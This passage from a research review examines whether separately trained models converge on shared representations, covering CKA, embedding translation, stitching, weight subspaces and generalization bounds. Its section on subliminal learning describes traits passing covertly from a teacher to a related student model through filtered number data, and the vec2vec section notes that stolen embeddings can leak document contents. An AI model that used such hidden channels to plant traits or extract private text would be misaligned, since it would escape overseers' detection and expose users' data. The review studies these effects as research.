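Koepke and colleagues also tested whether alignment still rises with capability in newer language models. On the original 1,024 pairs, they fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the alignment of the newer ones. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. It did better when they measured capability by text prediction (R² = 0.49) or commonsense sentence completion (R² = 0.30). However, they kept the vision model fixed, which could itself limit how much alignment is possible. With a million pairs, the trend disappeared at k = 10 and reappeared when k was 1% of the collection.

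To find out what the models share, they used labelled photos from ImageNet with captions of up to 500 words. They used rank correlation to compare the full ranking of distances in each pair of models. By this measure, image and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. The figure was higher on CKA, at 83–92%, because CKA depends mostly on a few dominant directions, and three directions accounted for 80% of the CKA score. When they kept only those three, the rank correlation between image and text was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

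Lengthening captions helped only up to 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise details differently and that missing information is not the main problem. They may be right, but a longer caption doesn't necessarily describe the visual details that a vision model uses to arrange images.

### Which inputs are close, and how close

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances. If models score high on neighbour overlap but low on CKA, either difference could be the cause. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (Junwon You and colleagues, September 2026) tried to separate the two possible causes.

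Minimum spanning trees make it possible to compare two models across the whole dataset without comparing distances. Each model's tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links, chosen to make their total length as short as possible. The tree overlap between two models is the share of links that appear in both trees, whatever their lengths.

Among the same 204 image–text pairs, tree overlap was significantly above chance in every pair and generally grew with model size. They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared neighbour or road a weight:

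w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and τ sets the tolerance. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

| Tolerance τ | Share of neighbour overlap left | Share of tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

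The scores had to fall, because the same mismatch lowers the score more under a stricter test, and at τ = 0.01 nearly all pairs still scored significantly above chance on both measures. The trend with model size also flattened on both measures as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the drop in scores. Junwon You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

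### Tests of different strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because they apply criteria of different strength to the same models. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on the order of those distances, which in turn implies agreement on every input's neighbours and on the spanning tree. Neither of these last two kinds of agreement implies the other. This kind of ordering is called a lattice.

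Suppose the distances between three texts are 3, 4 and 5 in one model, and the corresponding distances in another are 3, 5 and 7. They rank in the same order, so the neighbours and the tree are the same, but the distances are not proportional. The Platonic hypothesis, in its idealised form, is a claim about distances, which are at the top of the lattice, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

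Shi and colleagues first question how the best match over layers is calibrated. CKA's chance level varies between layers because it depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. After shuffling, the best match tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, even if the real best match is between other layers. If the highest chance level rises quickly with model size, calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the large model appears less aligned after calibration.

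They measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models in four families:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they used a fixed middle or final layer instead, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

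That seems fair, but their results don't establish global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends come from three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best match also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction, so the best-match step may not be the whole problem. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large activations before scaling the vectors to the same length. Without the cap, the trends for the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend that survived calibration may depend on a preprocessing choice.

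Their objection to the spanning tree is stronger, because tree overlap is mostly nearest-neighbour overlap. The tree must include every input's link to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one from the same input would make the tree shorter. These links made up about 88% of the tree links that image and language models shared. It therefore isn't surprising that tree overlap and nearest-neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.97 in Junwon You and colleagues' data. Almost all pairs of models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues found no clear trend with size.

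Shi and colleagues attribute the falling overlap on larger evaluation sets at least partly to a change of scale, because matching ten neighbours out of a million is a much finer test than matching ten out of a thousand. They confirm that scores are similar when the number of neighbours, k, is the same share of the collection. This explains the fall but doesn't resolve the problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts agreement at fine scales too.

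They also found that the mismatch in distances was mostly a disagreement about their order. Image and language models could have ordered all distances the same way and only stretched them differently, as in the example of the three texts, but allowing any such stretch explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line adjustment did.

### Why distances may differ

Two networks may place the same inputs at different distances from each other because their task doesn't determine those distances. Shi and colleagues show this with linear autoencoders, which compress data with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. Stretching the compressed vectors doesn't change the reconstruction if the second matrix undoes the stretch. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs matched in distances or neighbours at any finite amount of data tested. With weight decay, which penalises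 large parameters, the runs matched reliably from about 4,000 examples. Changing the training procedure can therefore fix this kind of mismatch, even though adding data can't. Larger image networks did not follow the theory closely, and some matched in neighbours even without weight decay.

Bangachev and colleagues offer an account of what the models do share. In May 2026, they proposed that alignment comes from the linear structure of representations. Each object has a small set of attributes, which are the same whatever model represents it. A model gives each attribute a direction and adds up the directions of the attributes that the object has, with some weights and some noise. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two objects is roughly a sum over their shared attributes:

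f(X₁)·f(X₂) ≈ Σ m₁ᵢm₂ᵢ, summed over attributes i that both objects have

The weights m₁ᵢ and m₂ᵢ measure how strongly the model represents attribute i in each object. Suppose a lighthouse shares "tower" and "white" with a windmill, and "sea" with a surfer. If a model gives every attribute a weight of 1, the lighthouse's similarity is 2 with the windmill and 1 with the surfer. If another model gives "tower" a weight of 1.2, "white" 1 and "sea" 1.4, the similarities are 2.44 and 1.96, so the windmill is still closer, but by less. With a weight of 2 for "sea", the surfer would be closer. Models whose weights don't differ too much therefore have the same neighbours, even if their distances differ.

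To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from image, text and multimodal models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original vectors, especially for models of different kinds. The features of different models also matched far better than they did after shuffling.

The account fits the pattern of shared neighbours and differing distances. But the sparse autoencoders were designed to find a few active features per input, so their success is limited evidence that the models themselves work this way. The features could also align better because the procedure discards very common and very rare ones. The experiments also did not include large models; the biggest had 4 billion parameters.

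### Agreement among language models

Language models could share a prior that matches nothing in an image model, so comparing language models with each other tests convergence more directly. These studies contain fewer such comparisons.

Koepke and colleagues gave the same ImageNet captions to six language models from different families and compared each model's ranking of the distances between captions of the same class, such as two descriptions of beagles. The rank correlations were high, between 0.94 and 0.98, so language models agree with each other on the kind of detail where image and language models diverge.

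Agreement between models that differ only in their random seed also holds up in larger collections. Shi and colleagues increased an evaluation set from 256 to 16,384 captioned images and kept k fixed. Each doubling reduced the typical overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between vision models, and by less than 1% between Pythia models that differed only in seed.

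None of these comparisons rules out ordinary explanations for the similarity. The Pythia pairs share their design and training data, so they show only that the random seed made little difference at this scale. The six families are more varied, but developers train most language models to predict the next token on overlapping web text. Two captions that share many words would probably be close in any of these models, and a count of shared words might reproduce much of the ranking.

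It is also unclear whether language models become more alike as they improve. Bangachev and colleagues found that alignment tended to be higher when both models in a pair had trained on more text, but their analysis mixed image and text models. Hu and colleagues used only language models to find the correlation with exam scores, but those models came from too few independent families to settle the question.

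### Which forms of convergence have support?

| | Image and language models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Agreement well above chance on broad categories and on coarse neighbourhoods | Much closer agreement, including on details, among the models compared so far |
| Disputed | Whether agreement on overall geometry grows with model size, and whether agreement on neighbours is still growing in recent models | Whether agreement grows with capability, apart from the effects of shared data and model family |
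| Unsupported | Convergence on the same distances and fine detail | Convergence on one geometry whatever the training text |

Similarity scores alone do not support the philosophical part of the Platonic hypothesis, that models converge on a representation of reality. Landau and Keren point out that two models may agree because both learned the same spurious correlation. They suggest a more modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

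## Is the shared structure used, and does it transfer between models?

Two models can agree on which inputs are similar without being able to use each other's vectors. Translating the vectors works well between many text-embedding models. Between models that generate text, translation works best in the middle layers, and only some pairs can use the translated vectors. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint share much more structure, which may account for most of the evidence for universal structure in networks' weights.

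### Translating without matched pairs

A text-embedding model turns a text into one vector, so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings by looking for nearby vectors. Translating one model's vectors into another's is easy with enough matched pairs, meaning both models' vectors for the same texts. Jha and colleagues wanted to translate without any matched pairs. Their program, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each model, all from different texts, and has to match the corresponding parts of the two sets.

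For each model, vec2vec has an input network, which maps the model's vectors into a shared space, and an output network, which maps them back out. A further network in the middle serves both models. To translate from a model called GTE to one called GTR, the program applies GTE's input network, the middle network and GTR's output network. Training adjusts all of these networks to meet four requirements:

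1. Translated vectors should look like real ones. Separate networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the two apart while vec2vec learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same for the two models' vectors in the shared space. This is adversarial training.
2. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
3. A vector that goes to the other model and back should also come out unchanged. This is cycle consistency.
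4. The similarities between translated vectors should fit the similarities in the target model.

The first three are not enough. Suppose each cloud contains equally large groups of texts about cooking and football. A program that mapped cooking to football and football to cooking, in both directions, would still produce realistic vectors and return each one to its starting point. The mistake would show up only in the distances to other groups, because cooking should be closer to gardening than football is. Vec2vec should therefore work only if the two clouds have similar, irregular shapes, so its success is good evidence of shared geometry.

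Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on passages from a set of search queries and Wikipedia answers. In most tests, they checked whether the translated vector was closer to the correct target vector than to any of 8,191 others. Five models gave 20 combinations of source and target, but six of these are not real tests. GTE, E5 and Stella all build on the language model BERT, and among them the correct match came first at least 99% of the time with no translation at all. Their vectors probably still share details from BERT. In the other 14 combinations, untranslated vectors practically never matched, and vec2vec had these results:

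| Texts | Correct vector ranked first |
|---|---|
| New passages of the same kind | 82–100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60%, typically about 12% |

Even 1% is far above chance, which is about 0.01% for the medical records. But these records are very similar, so the low scores may mean that the models agree less on fine distinctions. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, ranged from complete failure to 72%.

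Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between translations and their targets, which was 0.74 to 0.92 on the new passages. This figure is much less informative than how often the correct vector ranks first. From GTR to E5, vec2vec and an older matching method both averaged 0.83, but vec2vec ranked the correct vector first 84% of the time, while the older method almost never found it.

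The method is fragile. In a test on GTE and GTR, removing any one of cycle consistency, the similarity requirement, or the discriminators in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero. With only 10,000 vectors from GTE, accuracy was 1%. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

Jha and colleagues gave the translated embeddings to a program that reconstructs text from embeddings. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of 50 emails. So anyone who steals a database of embeddings may be able to learn what the documents were about without access to the model that produced the embeddings.

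### A rotation is nearly enough

Vec2vec's networks are nonlinear, so in principle they could create much of the compatibility between the two models. *Mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced them with a linear map. The method first centres both clouds of embeddings and scales every vector to the same length. It then divides each cloud into clusters and matches the clusters by comparing their similarities.

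For example, suppose one model's clusters are about cooking, gardening and law. Cooking and gardening have a similarity of 0.6, gardening and law 0.2, and cooking and law 0.1. In the other model, clusters 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.65, clusters 2 and 3 have 0.25, and clusters 1 and 2 have 0.15. The best match is cooking with 1, gardening with 3 and law with 2, and we can find it without knowing what the texts say.

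Dar then uses the matched clusters as landmarks and describes each text by its similarity to every landmark, which makes texts from the two models comparable. He pairs each vector with the average of its nearest counterparts from the other model and computes the rotation that best fits these pairs. He then applies the rotation, finds new counterparts and fits again, repeating this 50 to 100 times. Dar reports results that match or exceed vec2vec's, using 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million and an ordinary processor.

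A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can't make two differently shaped sets of vectors match. Dar's result is therefore better evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's, although his final map averages successive rotations, which allows a little stretching. The geometry also doesn't have to match exactly, because the right vector only has to be closer than the other candidates.

### From embeddings to generative models

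Embedding models are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so two of them should roughly agree on which texts are similar. Next-token prediction doesn't require this of a generative model's middle layers. The models in Jha and colleagues' main tests were also small, with at most 278 million parameters.

More importantly, an embedding is a model's final output, whereas the later layers of a generative model have to turn a middle layer's vector into a prediction. A translated vector could be close to the right one but lack something those layers need. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, tested this with a kind of swap test called stitching. They connected the early layers of one model to the late layers of another with a linear layer, which they trained so that the combined model would predict text well.

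Stitching worked at a range of depths in models from the OPT, Pythia, Mistral and Llama families, though the combined models made slightly worse predictions than the originals. They wrote fluently but not always correctly. One, made from two Pythia models, wrote that functional MRI produces images of the heart, when it measures brain activity. Middle layers were the easiest to connect. Late layers worked less well, and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, was extremely hard to connect to other layers.

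However, successful stitching may show only that the smaller model preserved its input, not that the two models share abstract concepts. Baek and colleagues were also able to connect a middle layer of one Pythia model to the second layer of a larger one. They conclude that middle layers still contain information about the original tokens, which a linear layer can recover. The larger model may therefore have processed the text almost from the beginning.

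In a simpler experiment, Baek and colleagues trained small networks to predict who descends from whom in the Kennedy family. Networks with different random initial weights all learned a map of the family, placing people on a plane so that each person's descendants lay within a cone. The researchers wrote one fixed rule for reading descent off the plane, and it worked almost perfectly on every network's map after a nearly linear adjustment, so the maps were interchangeable. But this was one small task with a simple solution, so the result may not extend to everything a language model learns.

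### Agreement before and after a decision

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of their results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. They compared the activations at the last token of each prompt, mainly with CKA:

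| Comparison | CKA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of processing | Before the decision: 0.875 | After the decision: 0.274 |
| Difficulty | Hard problems: 0.897 | Easy problems: 0.830 |
| Training | Untrained models: 0.864 | Trained models: 0.612 |

The decision is taken to occur at the first layer where a probe trained on that layer's activations predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. A problem counts as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it, and easy if at least ten did.

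They then tested whether models share information about correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly. When they removed the directions in a model's activations that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They conclude that models share a way of encoding their input but not a way of reasoning, and that the shared information about correctness has almost no effect on the answers.

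### How much do these results show?

High CKA scores are difficult to interpret with only 201 hard problems. On that many problems, unrelated random vectors would score about 0.91 if they had 2,000 dimensions and about 0.95 if they had 4,000. (The section on whether separately trained models arrive at the same geometry gives the formula for chance CKA.) The chance level for real activations is lower, but a score of 0.897 could still be partly an artefact of the small sample.

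Usama and Chang acknowledge the problem and report nearest-neighbour overlap, which was 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones. Chance is at most 5% here, so the models do resemble one another. The difference between hard and easy problems is less secure, because it held up in only two of the four subjects. It reversed in mathematics and nearly vanished for everyday situations. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem and makes the models' activations more alike. Attention did spread more in all six models they tested, but it can also spread more in longer prompts, so the length of the problems might explain the pattern.

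Having too few problems inflates scores, so it can't explain the fall from 0.875 to 0.274. Stitching also works less well in late layers, which supports the idea that models diverge there. However, Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.274 after the decision. Their decision point is also uncertain, because it depends on when a weak probe first beats chance.

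Even if late layers diverge, the models may not reason differently, because the last layers prepare the next-token prediction and the models split text into different tokens. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues also implies that two models with identical outputs can have a CKA below 1.

The evidence on correctness is weaker still. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the transferred probe's advantage is only about three percentage points. Removing directions that predict so little should hardly change a model's answers. The probe may also have detected which problems were easy, in which case we shouldn't expect the answers to depend on what it detected. The 1.5% figure comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved. If Usama and Chang tested every model on them, it amounts to about one changed answer in 70. The 5.5% figure is better supported,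 since it comes from eight models with 60 to 100 problems each.

The most surprising result is that untrained models are more alike than trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the architecture, and that training drives models apart. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an even larger drop in CKA for one pair of models, from about 0.81 before training to 0.01 after. But neighbour overlap rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. He suggests that a few very large activations distort CKA in trained models.

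Usama and Chang found higher neighbour overlap in untrained models too, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. The two studies may differ because Usama and Chang's problems repeat a lot of wording, while Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of concepts chosen to have different wording. An untrained network gives each token a random vector and mixes these vectors fairly evenly. Random vectors are almost perpendicular, so two texts end up close together mainly if they share many tokens. Two untrained networks can therefore give a text the same neighbours because both place texts with shared wording close together.

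If this explanation is right, a score of 0.864 for untrained models doesn't mean the architecture produces most of the similarity between trained ones. Trained models could be less similar overall but alike in ways that go beyond shared words. Researchers could check this by removing the similarity due to shared words and comparing trained and untrained models on what is left.

### Putting one model's activations into another

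In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit published a test of whether a model can use another model's activations while it writes. He used three models that read text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. He trained a small nonlinear network to convert one model's middle-layer activations for a question into another's, and checked whether the result was closer to the correct question than to 19 others.

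Between the left-to-right models, this worked for 45–50% of the questions, compared with 5% by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it worked for 5%, no better than chance. FLAN-T5 was the only encoder tested and was also trained differently from the others, so the failure isn't necessarily due to the direction of reading.

He then gave a model the prompt "Answer:", replaced its activations at the last position of one middle layer with converted ones, and had it generate 25 tokens. To score the output, he computed the model's own representation of it and found which of the 20 questions was closest to it. As a control, he inserted the converted activations for a different question.

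| Source and target | Correct question inserted | Wrong question inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result is fragile. Seven of 30 attempts succeeded, with a corrected p-value of 0.047, but the 30 attempts were ten questions tried three times each. The statistical test treats all 30 as independent, and repeated attempts at the same question probably aren't. If the seven successes came from only three questions, the same test applied to questions would give p = 0.25. Only the general subject seems to have transferred, since activations for a question about the square of 9 led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle.

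The two failures are also ambiguous. Conversion into Mistral's activations was as accurate as conversion into Phi-3's, so Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that similar representations don't guarantee a causal effect. But Mistral may be insensitive to a change at one position in one layer. Inserting Mistral's own activations for the same questions would show whether such a replacement can affect it at all. Cárdenas Piepereit fixed his criteria for success in advance, which adds some credibility. However, he worked alone and AI agents carried out the experiments and analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable.

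### Shared directions in the weights

Other researchers look for universal structure in the weights. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that networks with the same architecture learn weights that use the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of task, data or random initialisation. They don't compare different architectures, so even if the hypothesis is right, a Llama and a Mistral model could use unrelated directions.

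They collect many models and stack the weight matrices W from the same layer. They subtract an average μ and find the directions along which what remains varies most. They then keep only the leading directions, the columns of a matrix U, and rebuild each model's weights:

Ŵ = μ + UUᵀ(W − μ)

If the rebuilt model still performs well, those directions contain most of what it needs. The study covers more than 1,200 models:

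| Models | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters for Mistral-7B | 500 | One shared base model |
| Vision Transformers | About 500 | Downloaded, many probably from one checkpoint |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Downloaded |
| Llama 3 8B | 50 | Fine-tuned |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some trained from scratch |
| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | Trained from scratch |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Trained from scratch |
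| Flan-T5 | 8 | Downloaded |

An adapter is a small set of weights trained for a task while the base model stays unchanged. For the 500 Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the information. Adapters rebuilt from these directions worked well, including those for tasks that Kaushik and colleagues had left out when computing the directions. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. Kaushik and colleagues also used 16 directions to rebuild five Vision Transformers from outside the collection, and accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%.

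### Could a common checkpoint explain the result?

For most of these models, the shared structure could come from a common pretrained starting point. The Mistral adapters all modify the same base model, and the Llama models are fine-tuned. Many of the Vision Transformers have names that begin with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a widely used pretrained checkpoint.

If all the models in a collection come from one checkpoint with weights W₀, each model's weights are W₀ plus a usually small change. In the simplest version of the method, μ is the average over the models and the columns of their matrices, so it is a single column. Subtracting μ leaves most of W₀ in place. The analysis then finds the main directions of W₀, which the models share because they all started from W₀.

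In another version, μ is a full average matrix, and subtracting it does remove W₀. But the formula then adds μ back, so every rebuilt model starts from the average of the fine-tuned models. That average is probably close to the pretrained model and already contains most of the fine-tuned models' knowledge. Kaushik and colleagues also exclude the first and last layers of the Vision Transformers, and an image classifier uses its last layer to choose between its task's categories. A useful control would be to rebuild the models from μ alone, without the shared directions.

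The adapters avoid part of this problem because they don't contain W₀. But they were all trained to adjust the same network, so they may share directions that suit that network in particular. Each adapter is also the product of two matrices, B and A, and many pairs of matrices give the same product. Kaushik and colleagues analyse B and A separately and acknowledge that their result describes the stored matrices, not the resulting change to the model.

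The networks trained from scratch are better evidence. Classifiers rebuilt with directions computed from other ResNets had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. This required directions that accounted for 80% of the variation in the weights. At 60%, accuracy fell to 56.7%. The StyleGAN2 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors analysed were 3 × 3 image filters, which have only nine numbers each.

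None of the networks known to have been trained from scratch is a language model. Kaushik and colleagues offer a mathematical argument, but they present it as motivation rather than proof, and the part that links it to the weights assumes that all models start from the same initial weights. To test the hypothesis for language models, researchers could pretrain many models with the same architecture from different random initial weights. Before comparing the trained weights, they would have to match up the models' internal units, because reordering the units changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes.

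### Traits that pass only between related models

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models built from the same base model share something that other models lack. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When the student was a copy of the same base model, GPT-4.1 nano, it named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

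The preference generally didn't pass from teacher to student when they had different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues understood to have the same starting parameters. If the numbers had contained hidden references to owls that any language model could detect, students with different base models should have picked up the preference too.

A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start from parameters θ₀, and training has moved the teacher by a small step Δ. For an input x, let J(x) be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. One step of training the student to copy these outputs, with squared error and a small step size η, moves its parameters by:

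step = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, summed over the inputs x

The dot product of this step with Δ measures whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did:

step·Δ = η Σ ‖J(x)Δ‖²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, and it moves at least partly the same way if the teacher's outputs changed at all. This is true whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from other parameters, its J(x) is different and the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result. Neither version guarantees that the student will pick up any particular trait, so experiments have to test that.

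Subliminal learning shows that fine-tuning on the same data can have very different effects on models that start from different weights. It doesn't show that separately trained models have nothing in common, because a shared concept of owls could exist in all of them without affecting how they write random numbers.

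## Does the structure built in pretraining decide how a model generalises?

In small models trained on a synthetic world, structure from pretraining strongly influences how a model generalises after fine-tuning. Evidence from larger language models also supports this, but it is mostly correlational. In theory, the influence should be greatest when the fine-tuning data fit more than one rule.

### What a good prior guarantees

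Anyone who tries enough rules on a dataset will eventually find one that fits by luck. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes Occam's razor as the principle that a simple explanation is less likely to fit by accident. The Occam bound makes this exact. Let P(h) be the prior weight of a hypothesis h, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and let n be the number of independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies:

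test error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

The test error is the error rate on new examples from the same source as the training examples.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a single hypothesis picked in advance, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). We allow each hypothesis h a failure probability of δP(h). Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the square root above. The prior weights add up to at most 1, so the failure probabilities add up to at most δ, and the bound holds for all hypotheses at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

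With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2^(−100) has a test error at most 0.06 above its training error. With a weight of 2^(−10,000), the bound on the gap rises to 0.59, which is too loose to be useful for a yes/no question. If all hypotheses in a finite set H have equal weight, ln 1/P(h) equals ln |H|, the form that *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses. A better prior tightens the bound, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a prior that doesn't match the data can loosen it.

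*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the prior must not depend on the training examples but may depend on other data, so pretraining can enter the bound through the prior. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) treats the base model as known and applies Solomonoff's prior to the change made by fine-tuning, so changes with shorter descriptions get more weight. A skill that would take millions of bits to describe from scratch might take only a few thousand as a change to a base model, in which case far fewer examples can guarantee that it generalises. The guarantee fails if the fine-tuning examples were already in the pretraining data, which is hard to rule out for text from the web.

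### When the data fit two rules

The Occam bound covers only new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to flag urgent messages. In its training data, every urgent message is about a missed payment and is written in capitals, and no other message has either property. "Flag missed payments" and "flag capitals" both fit perfectly. Bayes' rule compares them as follows:

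P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = [P(data | h₁) / P(data | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

Because both rules fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the missed-payment rule has a prior weight of 2^(−20) and the capitals rule has one of 2^(−26), the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of missed payments, however many examples the company has.

The Occam bound is almost the same for the two rules. With 10,000 examples, it allows a gap of 0.029 for one and 0.032 for the other. Yet the rules give opposite answers for a message about a missed payment written in ordinary lower case.

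A neural network doesn't calculate these odds. Pretraining might break the tie, but so might the order of the fine-tuning examples or the learning rate. The argument shows only that something besides the data must break the tie, so we need experiments to find out how much depends on pretraining.

### How far language models can be compressed

If every parameter is counted at full precision, the Occam bound for a large model is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. A billion parameters of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to describe, more than almost any dataset could support.

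*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first useful generalization bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. Its method restricts training to a small set of directions in parameter space and then compresses the result. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), these bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper counts each token, rather than each document, as a data point and reports bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

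In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter description of a model by encoding how it learns instead of its parameters. A student model generates many candidate training texts from a known random seed, and a stronger teacher picks one for the student to learn from. The code only records which candidate the teacher picked. This takes about KL(teacher, student) bits, so the code is short when the two models nearly agree.

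For example, a teacher might correctly give a coin a 90% chance of heads while a student gives it 50%. Recording the teacher's choices then takes about 0.53 bits per flip, while the older method, which records a particular series of flips using the student's predictions, takes 1 bit per flip. Once the student has learned the correct probability, the first figure falls to almost zero, but the older method still takes 0.47 bits per flip to record randomness from which the student learns nothing.

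The new code takes about one bit per parameter for models trained on a compute-optimal amount of text. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, and the bounds improve as models grow. At the same loss, larger models also had shorter codes. This supports the idea that large networks learn simpler functions than their parameter counts suggest, which Huh and colleagues proposed as one reason for convergence. But two simple functions can still differ. The bounds also concern text like the training text, and the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

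### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Another way to measure what pretraining contributes is to ask how many adjustable numbers a model needs to learn a new task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) writes the parameters of a fine-tuned model as:

θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model, θ_d is a list of d numbers, and P is a fixed rule that spreads them over all the parameters. Training changes only θ_d. The task's intrinsic dimension for that model is the smallest d at which training reaches a chosen level of performance.

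In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that pretrained language models have a low intrinsic dimension for fine-tuning. Yang and Park cite this as part of the reason fine-tuning needs so little data, and the Occam bound shows why it would help. If 200 numbers of 8 bits each describe the change made by fine-tuning, its code is 1,600 bits long. With 10,000 examples, the generalisation gap is then at most 0.24, however many parameters the model has. If fine-tuned models also share directions in their weights, as Kaushik and colleagues propose, the code could be shorter still.

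The original method used random directions for P. These work poorly in larger models, so *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* uses low-rank adapters instead. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses the same term for a different quantity, the number of dimensions that a model's activations effectively occupy. It reports values between 5 and 38 for models whose activation vectors have 768 to 4,096 numbers, and calls the measure only a weak indicator of generalisation.

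A low intrinsic dimension shows that a pretrained model can reach a solution with a small change, but not which solution it will reach when several fit the data.

### Models that differ only in their seed

Yang and Park tested how much that choice depends on pretraining by training many models on the same data, which describes a synthetic world of 5,175 cities with known coordinates. The training text refers to the cities by code names and states seven kinds of geometric relations among them. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two cities. The text never gives these cities' coordinates, so a model has to work out the map from the relations.

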